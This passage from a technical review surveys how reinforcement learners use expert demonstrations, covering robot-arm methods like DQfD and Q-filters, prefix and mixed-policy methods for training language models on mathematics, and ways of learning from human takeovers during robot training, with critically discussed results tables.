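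The RLPD paper describes its method as agnostic to data quality. This is fair in that nothing forces the learner to copy, and the paper's data ranged from a few expert demonstrations to large collections of mediocre attempts. But the recordings still have to contain something useful. If the reward is sparse and no recording gets near the goal, half of every batch contains no information about how to reach it. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

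### Ranking the expert's action first

An earlier solution to the problem of untried actions was to push their values below the expert's. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this for Atari games, where the learner chooses from at most 18 actions. For each demonstrated state s with expert action a_E, their method, DQfD, adds the loss

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

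The margin l is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the critic's value is 0.6 for the expert's action and 0.5 for the best alternative, the loss is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.7, even though the expert's action already has the highest value. The loss is zero only when the value of the expert's action exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8.

The full loss adds this margin term, which applies only to demonstrations, to a one-step error, a ten-step error and a penalty on large network weights. DQfD makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone before it starts acting in the environment. It adjusts the share of demonstrations in each batch much as Vecerik and colleagues' method does.

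A person demonstrated each of 42 games by playing it three to twelve times. Over the first million steps of practice, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the games than the same kind of learner without demonstrations, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games. A network trained only to imitate the demonstrations did worse than the human player in every game.

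Hester and colleagues also tried filling the buffer with the same demonstrations at the start, or mixing them into every batch, without a supervised loss. Both methods worked much less well on the two games tested, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. RLPD's later success without such a loss does not necessarily contradict this, because the margin loss and RLPD's layer normalisation both keep untried actions from getting absurd values, and the simpler Atari methods had neither.

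The margin assumes that the demonstrated action is the best one. If the player hesitated at the edge of a platform, the loss keeps pushing the learner to rank hesitating above every other action in that state, no matter how much evidence there is that jumping is better. The 14 games show that a learner can still surpass its demonstrator overall, partly because it spends much of its time in states that no demonstration covers.

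### Copying only the better actions

A robot's movements are continuous, so a program can't list the alternatives and rank them. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, instead add a cloning loss, which measures the distance between the learner's movement π(sᵢ) and the recorded one aᵢ:

L_BC = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Each update moves the policy in the direction λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC, to increase the expected return J and reduce the behavior-cloning loss L_BC. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed. Each batch contains 1,024 transitions from practice and 128 from demonstrations, and the cloning loss applies only to the demonstration transitions.

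Used in this form, the loss would always tie the learner to the demonstrator's mistakes. Nair and colleagues therefore add a Q-filter, which keeps a term of the sum only if

Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

Suppose the plug is just above the socket. The demonstrator lowered it by 2 mm, and the learner would lower it by 8 mm. The critic assigns these movements values of 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. Because the demonstrated movement has the higher value, the term stays in the loss. It equals (8 − 2)² = 36 and pulls the learner towards the smaller movement.

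In another recorded state, the plug is still far from the socket. The demonstrator paused to look and moved it only 1 mm, while the learner would move it 8 mm. If the critic's value is 0.60 for the demonstrator's movement and 0.65 for the learner's, the filter removes the imitation term and the learner doesn't copy the pause. Imitation therefore fades state by state as the learner improves, without a preset schedule.

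### Stacking blocks in 2017

Nair and colleagues, whose demonstration method served as a baseline for sticky mittens, tested it mainly on a simulated arm that had to build a tower of blocks. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, including some with dropped blocks, and rejected more than half of their recordings because the tower had fallen over. The learner also used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the state it ended in had been the goal, so the learner can also learn from failed attempts.

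The table shows success rates in per cent. The agent receives a "sparse" reward only when the tower is complete, and a "step" reward for each block in place. The first block starts in position, so a tower of six requires five placements.

| Tower and reward | Demonstrations and Q-filter | The same, with resets | Cloning | Hindsight replay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99 | 97 | 65 | 0 |
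| 3 blocks, sparse | 99 | 89 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 blocks, sparse | 1 | 54 | not given | not given |
| 4 blocks, step | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 blocks, step | 49 | 50 | not given | not given |
| 6 blocks, step | 4 | 32 | not given | not given |

The resets, which started some attempts from states in the demonstrations, helped with the tallest towers but hurt with the shorter ones. Cloning first and then practising did no better than cloning alone, because the untrained critic destroyed the copied policy, as in Uchendu and colleagues' experiment.

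These results were impressive at the time, but they come from only five runs with three blocks, two each with four and five blocks, and one with six. Each figure is also either the best success rate a run reached at any point or the median of those best rates across runs.

The cloning loss mattered more than the filter. Without the cloning loss, the learner took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never completed a taller tower. It placed one block and stopped, because placing another might knock down what it had built. Removing the filter slowed learning with three blocks but gave mixed results with more blocks.

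### When the critic misleads the filter

The Q-filter relies on the critic being accurate. Suppose the critic's training data contains no 8 mm movements with the plug above the socket, and the critic wrongly values them at 0.9. The filter then discards the demonstration where the learner needs it. This error is likely because training pushes the policy towards actions the critic overrates.

Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, identify a further problem with this comparison. Both values assume that the learner acts afterwards, so a single movement lasting a fraction of a second changes them little. If the learner nearly always fails, the critic might value the expert's movement at 0.06 and the learner's at 0.05, and errors in the estimates can easily exceed that difference.

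Their remedy uses a second value function, Q^G, trained on data from the guiding controller and then left unchanged. The learner copies the controller when

Q^G(s, a_G) > Q(s, π(s))

where a_G is the controller's action. If the controller usually succeeds from this state, the comparison is now between perhaps 0.70 and 0.05, and the learner copies. As its own value rises, it copies less.

But the new filter compares two whole futures, so it can credit an action for what happens later. Suppose the demonstrator's pause now comes from a controller that goes on to insert the plug, so Q^G is 0.6. The learner moves sensibly here but tends to fail at the socket, so its value is 0.3. The filter therefore makes the learner copy the pause, although the learner's own movement was better. Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suspect that it may not be serious.

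They tested the filters on three simulated tasks with hand-written controllers. The controller for picking up and placing a block always succeeded, while the one for sliding a puck reached the target in only 21 per cent of cases. The original filter copied few actions at first and settled at around 30 to 50 per cent, whatever the controller's quality. The new filter copied a large share of the perfect controller's actions and fewer of the others'. The new filter did considerably better on picking and placing, but both filters ended at the same level on the other two tasks, so the abstract's claim of increased performance in all environments is too strong.

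With a cloning loss that faded linearly over 500,000 steps, the agent learned fastest at first and matched the filters when pushing a block. With the weak sliding controller, it succeeded at all in only one of five runs. This is good evidence for adapting to the controller's quality, though the new filter needs a controller that the program can query in every sampled state, and data to estimate the controller's value.

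### A penalty for straying from a controller

A policy that gives probabilities to actions can also imitate a controller's probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π‖π_G) = Σ over a of π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π_G(a|s)]

D is zero when the learner's probabilities π match the controller's π_G, and large when the learner favours actions that the controller almost never takes. Subtracting ξD from the reward at each step keeps the learner close to the controller, and lowering ξ during training lets the learner move away. This approach relies on the controller's behaviour being a reasonable place to start, and on someone lowering ξ before the penalty holds the learner back.

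It discourages unusual actions without blocking them. Rana and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) that it therefore gives only limited guarantees of safety during training.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a controller both to set a penalty and to supply data. In its simulated motorway, two slow vehicles box in the learner's car. To escape, the car has to slow down, change lanes behind the neighbouring vehicle and then overtake. Slowing down reduces the reward, so an ordinary learner tends to stay where it is. A simple rule-based controller carries out the manoeuvre reliably but slowly.

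The controller picks one of nine combinations of acceleration and steering. Zhang and colleagues gave its choice a probability of 0.9 and each of the other eight 0.0125 to make the KL divergence finite. A learner that always agrees has a divergence of log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, and one that always takes a particular other action has log(1/0.0125) ≈ 4.4. With the initial ξ of 2, the penalty for that disagreement is 8.8 per step, while the reward for good driving is at most about 1. ξ is tied to a coefficient that the learning algorithm adjusts during training, so it doesn't follow a fixed schedule.

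They also recorded 200 episodes of the controller's driving. These recordings made up 60 per cent of each batch at first and were no longer used after 1,000 episodes of practice. Adding 2 to the reward for every recorded action worked better than a DQfD-style margin loss.

| Method | Escapes (%) | Collisions (%) | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 100 | 0 | 24.7 |
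| Learner without help | 0 | 0 | 21.3 |
| Penalty only | 0 | 0 | 26.8 |
| Recorded driving only | 100 | 5 | 36.7 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 44.9 |

The recordings mattered most. Surprisingly, the penalty alone never led to an escape, even though the controller always escapes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty limited exploration. It may also have weakened before the critic learned the value of overtaking.

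The evidence that the penalty prevents collisions is weak. The recordings-only learner and another method in the paper both have a collision rate of 5 per cent. The other method's reported standard deviation is exactly what one crash in 20 test drives would give, so if the recordings-only learner had the same number of drives, it also crashed only once. The rates are for finished policies and don't include collisions during training.

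The low discount factor also made the task unusually hard for a learner without help. It was 0.8 with two decisions per second, so a reward five seconds away counted for only 11 per cent of its value. With a higher discount factor, the learner might have found the manoeuvre by itself. The tests used the same traffic situation as the training.

### Training a robot from one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use a single recording both as data and as a path for correcting the robot, so the recording also acts as a simple controller during training. Their system, AutoSERL, extends SERL and replaces the person who watches the robot and corrects it by remote control in a related system, HIL-SERL.

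At each step, a program compares the gripper's position with a short stretch of the recorded path. This stretch moves forward during the attempt. If the nearest point on the stretch lies ahead and is more than 2 cm away, a motion planner steers the gripper to within 5 mm of it. This stops the robot from hovering in one place or wandering off.

A separate rule applies when the robot gets stuck near the object. If it has made almost no progress along the path in 20 steps, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays the recording up to the point of stable contact. The program stores the corrected movements with the demonstration, so the expert data grow during training. All help ends once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

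Liu, Yu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks with two real robots. It succeeded in all 50 unassisted test attempts on each task. The table gives the training time that AutoSERL and HIL-SERL needed to reach this level, and the number of successes out of 50 for three other methods. SERL trained for as long as AutoSERL, and MILES imitates a single demonstration.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) | SERL | Cloning | MILES |
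|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert USB plug | 8 | 6 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Insert power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 33 |
| Hang up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Hang up clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 | 37 | 42 |
| Hang up spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Open drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

AutoSERL did at least as well as SERL on every task using one demonstration, whereas SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20. On power-plug insertion, five runs with different random seeds all reached or came close to 100 per cent success. The demonstration did not have to be efficient, since the robot learned to insert the plug in 54 steps from a deliberately imperfect recording of 99.

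One demonstration was enough only when combined with the correction rules. In the insertion tasks, removing the recovery rule made the system worse than SERL, because the remaining corrections could steer the robot into positions where it got stuck. In the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined when the corrections were left on permanently. The thresholds also needed tuning, and both larger and smaller values gave worse results on the power plug task.

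AutoSERL removes the work of correcting the robot, but a person still has to record a successful path that stays clear of obstacles, choose two recovery points on it, and label the outcomes of attempts by hand to provide the reward.

The main tests also used fixed starting positions, which makes a single path much more useful. AutoSERL still learned better than SERL when the power plug started up to 3 cm from its usual position in either horizontal direction, but the socket stayed in place and the program kept its corrections on throughout training. Every task involved one held object and one target. Liu, Yu and colleagues state that a single path doesn't contain enough information to recover from widely varied failures. They did not report collisions or damage during training, so the experiments don't establish how much safer the automatic corrections made training.

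## Expert solutions in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model is the policy, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the problem plus the model's output so far. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A solution can run to thousands of tokens and one wrong step can spoil it, so a hard problem resembles the combination lock. Expert help is often available, because many problems come with a worked solution and a stronger model can write others.

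### When all eight attempts fail

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. As *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains, this saves the computation and memory that a separate value network would need. The model instead makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight, and attempt i gets the advantage

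Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts fails all eight 92 per cent of the time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *BREAD* that a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the 256 problems in a batch. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such problems and a model's relative performance, though weaker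 models would fail more often anyway.

Some remedies need no expert. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* proposes moving attempts from easy problems to hard ones, which helps when successes are rare but attainable with more attempts. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

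*POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) reports that rewarding more varied output made the model's text increasingly random without making more hard problems solvable. Mixing in easier problems didn't help either. The model kept improving on problems it could already solve, which slowed its progress on the hard ones.

### Putting an expert solution in the group

The most direct way to use an expert is to add a correct solution to the group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LUFFY. In each group of eight solutions, the learner writes seven and DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, writes the eighth.

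If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the mean reward is 1/8. LUFFY leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the expert's solution then has an advantage of 7/8 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/8. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage is only 1/8, the same as that of each successful attempt, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. Imitation therefore weakens on each problem as the learner gets better at solving it, without a preset schedule.

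The expert's tokens need a correction because the policy gradient assumes the learner chose its own actions. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight, the learner's probability of writing the token divided by the expert's. The expert's probabilities are usually unavailable, and the two models may divide text into tokens differently. Yan and colleagues therefore set the expert's probability to 1, which leaves a weight equal to the learner's probability π. *MOER* (2026), a later paper that builds on the same framework, calls this standard practice.

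With this weight, the learner mostly copies tokens to which it already assigns a high probability. For a given advantage, the strength of an update on a token is at most proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. Tokens as unlikely as the second, from which the learner probably has most to learn, have about a twenty-fifth of the effect. The learner's output also quickly becomes less varied. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, this naive mixing improved the model rapidly at first, but its lead over training without an expert eventually disappeared.

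LUFFY replaces the weight π with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

This function is steepest for small π, so it strengthens the updates on unlikely tokens. In the example, the update strength becomes about 0.07 for the likely token and 0.08 for the unlikely one.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 45,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning without an expert. Behaviour cloning, called supervised fine-tuning in the language-model literature, averaged 44.1, or 48.2 when followed by reinforcement learning.

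Yan and colleagues also claim an advantage of more than 6.2 points for LUFFY on three tests outside mathematics, but that is over an earlier published model. The advantage over their own learner without an expert was only 0.5 points.

### A bug in the comparison

LUFFY's reported advantage over cloning followed by reinforcement learning did not hold up. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced it to bugs in training software. To save memory, training programs process a batch in several pieces and add up the gradients. In one configuration of DeepSpeed, a popular training library, only the gradient from the first piece reached the optimiser. A second, less damaging bug weighted the pieces incorrectly. LUFFY was trained with different software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the cloned models in the comparison.

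Limozin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same base model and training data. The table gives average scores on the six mathematics tests.

| Method | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

The new LUFFY figure comes from a single run, but even the original 50.1 is below the corrected score for cloning alone. Four other methods that combine copying and practice, tested on the same data, also scored below 57.0 in mathematics, although one of them did better on tests in other subjects.

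The gap was larger with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model trained on little mathematical reasoning. On a smaller set of tests, cloning followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7, while the best mixed method scored 21.5. Yan and colleagues had reported that LUFFY could train this model on hard problems where ordinary reinforcement learning got no reward, but in Limozin and colleagues' experiment, LUFFY's training reward on Llama stayed largely flat for 500 steps.

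In robotics, imitating the expert before starting reinforcement learning often failed because an untrained critic then ruined the imitated policy. GRPO has no critic, which may partly explain why imitation followed by reinforcement learning works well here. The data also suited imitation, since the learner had about 46,000 long solutions from a strong model. For many hard problems, by contrast, the only available solution is a short one written by a person.

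### Starting partway through a solution

A language model can learn from an expert solution without copying it. The training program adds the first part of the solution, called a prefix, to the problem, and the model writes the rest. The program then updates the model only on the tokens the model wrote. This method applies jump-starting to text, with the prefix in place of the guide's steps.

BREAD, a method by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, searches for a suitable prefix of the expert's solution whenever all eight attempts at a problem fail. It divides the solution into ten parts and starts by supplying the first five. If all eight continuations fail, it supplies more, and if all succeed, it supplies less, until some succeed and some fail. As the learner improves, it needs shorter prefixes and eventually none.

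The experiments with BREAD used two small Qwen2.5 models and two collections of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder NuminaMath-CoT. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Model and problems | GRPO alone | Cloning, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 1.5 billion, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
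| 3 billion, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

BREAD clearly outperformed both alternatives only in the last row. However, it used expert solutions for only 37 per cent of the NuminaMath-CoT problems and 19 per cent of the MATH problems, whereas cloning used them for every problem. In the last case, it also needed only a quarter of the training steps to match the final accuracy of cloning followed by GRPO.

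Other methods control the amount of help differently. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large model by revealing part of the reasoning for hard problems, then revealing less as the model improved. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the prefix to keep the success rate near a target. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when a whole group of attempts fails.

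Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, keeps each prefix fixed. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, and took prefixes from human-written solutions. For each problem, they tried prefixes of a few evenly spaced lengths and chose the shortest with which the model succeeded at least once. Half of the hard training examples included a prefix, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue it.

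The table shows success rates in per cent, all measured without a prefix. "One of 16" means that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and their figures are for single attempts.

| Training | Hard problems, single attempt | Hard problems, one of 16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
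| Hard problems with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Cloning the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The models trained on the hard problems, so only the competition results measure progress on new problems. Without easy problems in training, the prefixes raised the single-attempt success rate by only two points but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by nearly ten, so the successes were spread over more problems. With 1,000 easy problems included, ordinary training made little progress on the hard ones in single attempts. The prefixes restored most of the lost progress, but their benefit on AIME almost disappeared.

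Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, use a model's own successful solutions as guidance, so they don't need a stronger expert. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, already trained on examples of long reasoning, had failed in all of 512 attempts. They then let the same model keep trying until it had solved each problem once. Each problem appeared in the training set once on its own and three times with a prefix of 40 to 80 per cent of the successful solution.

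On the training problems without prefixes, the model's final accuracy was more than 45 points higher than with the best alternative, which cloned the same solutions before reinforcement learning. It also reached any given accuracy with about half the compute, even including the compute used to find the solutions. Its single-attempt success rate on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent.

### Solving the problem without the prefix

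Setlur and colleagues tested whether a model that always starts partway through a solution learns only to finish solutions. They trained exclusively on problems with prefixes. Accuracy rose first for prefixes of about the trained length, then for shorter ones, and finally for problems without any. When the training prefixes were all very long, accuracy without a prefix took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 steps.

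A neural network uses the same parameters throughout a solution, so practice late in the solution can change its behaviour at the beginning. A learner with a separate table entry for each state could not improve in this way. In one problem, most prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90 per cent of its continuations. During training it gradually dropped the theorem and adopted another approach that had appeared in less than 2 per cent. It made the same change when it attempted the problem without a prefix, so it had not simply memorised the expert's route.

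Qu and colleagues offer a further explanation. Models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so a model given a prefix may restate or rework part of it and thus practise the beginning of the solution too. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the prefix. It then solved more problems with prefixes but did worse without them. This is good evidence that the overlap matters, at least for a model that already revises its own reasoning.

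A prefix that makes a problem easier is not necessarily the best one for learning. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea by training a second model to write hints. The second model's reward depends on whether a hint leads to a mix of successes and failures, and on whether what is learned with the hint is likely to help without it.

### Rewarding agreement with expert steps

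Prefixes still depend on the learner reaching a correct answer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward each step for resembling the expert's. Their program divides a solution into numbered steps. It gives the learner the problem and the steps so far, and the learner writes some private reasoning followed by the next step. The reward compares only that step with the expert's:

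R = 2M / T

The reward is 2M/T, where M is the amount of text in matching passages and T is the combined length of the two steps. If the learner's step has 80 characters, the expert's has 100 and 60 match, the reward is 120/180 = 0.67. Output in the wrong format gets −1. Eight wrong steps usually resemble the expert's to different degrees, so they get different rewards and their advantages are not all zero.

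Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model's average score over four mathematics tests was 24.6 before training, 24.5 after reinforcement learning on final answers, and 16.6 after cloning the full reasoning. A method that starts the learner near the end of an expert solution and gradually moves the starting point backwards scored 26.6. Training with step rewards scored 27.6, or 28.3 when followed by reinforcement learning on final answers.

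The lead over prefixes is uncertain. The paper reports an average of 27.6 for step rewards, but the individual scores it lists average 26.9, which would reduce the lead from 1.0 point to 0.3. The method also depended on discarding groups whose rewards were nearly equal. Without this filter, it scored 24.7, almost the same as the untrained model.

The gains were larger in software repair, where the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the steps were commands in 5,000 recorded repairs. Given the files that needed changing, a coding model with seven billion parameters fixed 14.8 per cent of the problems in the SWE-Bench Verified test, up from 5.8 per cent before training. When it also had to find the files, it fixed 8.6 per cent, up from 3.2. A model trained to imitate expert repairs fixed 8.4 per cent when given the files and 4.2 per cent when it had to find them. But that model dates from 2024,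 before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have learned from different recordings, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Text similarity is also a crude measure of quality. A correct step that takes a different route from the expert's gets little reward, while a step that copies the expert's wording but changes a minus sign gets almost full reward. Later reinforcement learning on final answers can correct some of this. *H²R* (2026) avoids the problem by rewarding good reasoning only when the final answer is correct, but a group of eight wrong answers then has zero advantages again, so it relies on hints to make correct answers more common.

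### New abilities or faster learning

Researchers disagree about whether expert guidance teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test gives the model many attempts at each problem. If training raises the single-attempt success rate but not the share of problems solved at least once in, say, 32 attempts, it has probably only made existing solutions more frequent.

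Prefixes do more by this measure. In Setlur and colleagues' experiment, they kept raising the share of training problems solved within 32 attempts, while the other methods levelled off. Yet all the expert solutions in the main experiment came from the learner itself, so it could already solve every problem given enough attempts. If it solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of solving it in 32. Raising this chance to near certainty is very useful, but it strengthens an ability the learner already had.

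Qu and colleagues' results also show that repeated failure is weak evidence that a problem is out of a model's reach. Their model had failed each hard problem 128 times, but ordinary reinforcement learning still raised its success rate on them to 13.6 per cent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used a looser criterion, selecting 500 problems that a cloned model had failed three times. Even a model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. After training on 400 of these problems, only BREAD made clear progress on the other 100. This is evidence that BREAD speeds up learning on hard problems, but it doesn't show that the problems were previously out of reach.

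The best evidence that expert solutions can teach a model something new comes from cloning. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60 per cent after cloning, but near zero with the mixed methods. They attribute the difference to mathematical knowledge that the model lacked before cloning. Qu and colleagues likewise expect that when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, prefixes may not be enough and it may have to train on the expert's text.

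### Experts with a different style

Copying can also make the learner worse when the expert writes very differently from it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to clone 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 25.8 to 12.1 per cent. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, cloning human solutions lowered the AIME score from 48.1 to 33.9 per cent, and the team could not get LUFFY to train stably on them.

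Limozin and colleagues, however, got excellent results from cloning DeepSeek-R1. Compared with Zhang, Huang and colleagues, they used about 46 times as many solutions and a larger model that specialised in mathematics. Their findings also raise the possibility that software errors worsened the results of cloning in other studies, but they did not test the cloned models from BREAD, POPE or Deng and colleagues' paper.

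Differences in style matter much less when expert solutions are used as prefixes than when they are used as training targets. Training Qu and colleagues' model to reproduce human solutions damaged it, but giving it prefixes of those solutions helped. Setlur and colleagues found that prefixes written by a Qwen model helped a Llama model about as much as prefixes from the Llama model itself. This fits the coverage assumption from jump-starting, which requires the expert to reach useful states but not to choose actions worth copying.

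However, the learner must understand the prefix. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may be unable to follow the expert's argument even when given the full solution. They suggest asking the expert for simpler solutions.

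## Human takeovers during robot training

A person watching a robot practise can take over to correct mistakes as they happen, whereas experts who write solutions for language models do so before training starts, without seeing the learner's mistakes. How much the robot gains from takeovers depends on when people step in, how well they steer, and how the training program uses the resulting data.

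### A training session

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session with a robot arm. The person first records 10 to 20 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in the direction the person pushes it. The learner then controls the arm while the person watches. If the arm gets stuck pressing a plug against the rim of the socket, for example, the person takes over with the knob, lifts the plug, centres it over the socket and releases the knob. The learner carries on from there. After each attempt, the person puts the arm and the objects in new starting positions. The learner trains throughout the session, using a record of who made each movement.

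The actions in such a session come from a mixture of two policies:

π′(a|s) = g · π_h(a|s) + (1 − g) · π(a|s)

Here π is the learner's policy, π_h is the person's, and g is the probability that the person is in control. Because the person has been watching, g can depend on the last few seconds as well as the current state. Training methods differ in whether they rely on the timing of interventions, which g describes, or on the quality of the corrections, which depends on π_h.

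### Four uses of a correction

Suppose the learner acts for 40 steps and jams the plug, the person acts for 15 steps and frees it, and the learner then inserts it in another 20.

HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, copies the person's 15 movements. In DAgger the expert labels the states that the learner reached, whereas here the person takes the controls. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, give a loss of this kind:

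L = −E[I(s) · log π(a_h|s)]

I(s) is 1 when the person is in control and 0 otherwise, and a_h is the person's action. Training uses no reward and ignores the learner's own 60 steps, so what the learner learns depends entirely on the person steering well. Peng and colleagues report that the original real-world task was driving a vehicle along a straight road.

HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2025, stores all 75 steps in the replay buffer and learns from the task reward. It also adds the person's 15 steps to a separate buffer of demonstrations and trains on both buffers, as RLPD does. The critic estimates how useful each movement was from the eventual success. If the person lifted the plug much too high, the loss does not train the learner to copy that movement. But the method ignores the fact that the person took over at step 41, which suggests that something had gone wrong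 by then.

RLIF (Luo et al., 2024) uses the timing of takeovers as a training signal. It gives the last step before a takeover a negative reward, such as −1. The critic passes this penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step ten steps earlier still receives about 90% of it. The learner therefore tries to avoid takeovers. The person can steer badly without doing much harm, but has to take over at sensible moments.

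Proxy value propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no task reward. At each of the person's 15 steps, it trains the critic towards a value of +1 for the person's action a_h and −1 for the action a_n that the learner would have taken:

L = |Q(s, a_h) − 1|² + |Q(s, a_n) + 1|²

An ordinary update with a reward of zero then spreads these values to other states. This saves the designer from building a program that detects success, but it can also credit the wrong steps. Step 40 jammed the plug, but it led to a state where an available action had a value of 1, so the update moves step 40's value towards 0.99.

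### Fifteen minutes with a mobile robot

The 2025 version of PVP adds a copying loss like HG-DAgger's. Peng and colleagues used it to train a wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people, using colour and depth images. They also trained this robot and a four-legged one to follow a walking person. Each training run had 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and took less than 15 minutes in total.

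They compared the results with behaviour cloning trained on about the same number of human-controlled steps, using 20 trials for each test. In the corridor, the robot avoided fixed obstacles in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for cloning, and moving people in 90 per cent, compared with 45 per cent. The four-legged robot followed a person through a sharp turn in every trial, while the cloned policy always lost the person, although nobody had made such a turn during training.

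This is good evidence for collecting data where the learner fails. It is weaker evidence for the +1 and −1 values, because cloning was the only other method tested on the real robots. In a driving simulation, the new version needed less expert help than the original PVP, but that help came from a trained policy rather than a person.

### Several methods on one arm

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using takeovers on a single robot arm. The table shows success rates in per cent without human help. HACO learns from takeovers without the task reward, and SILRI combines reinforcement learning with copying the person's actions. PVP is modified here so that it assigns a smaller value to the person's action, and only at the first step of a takeover.

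| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| HG-DAgger | 64 | 26 | 12 |
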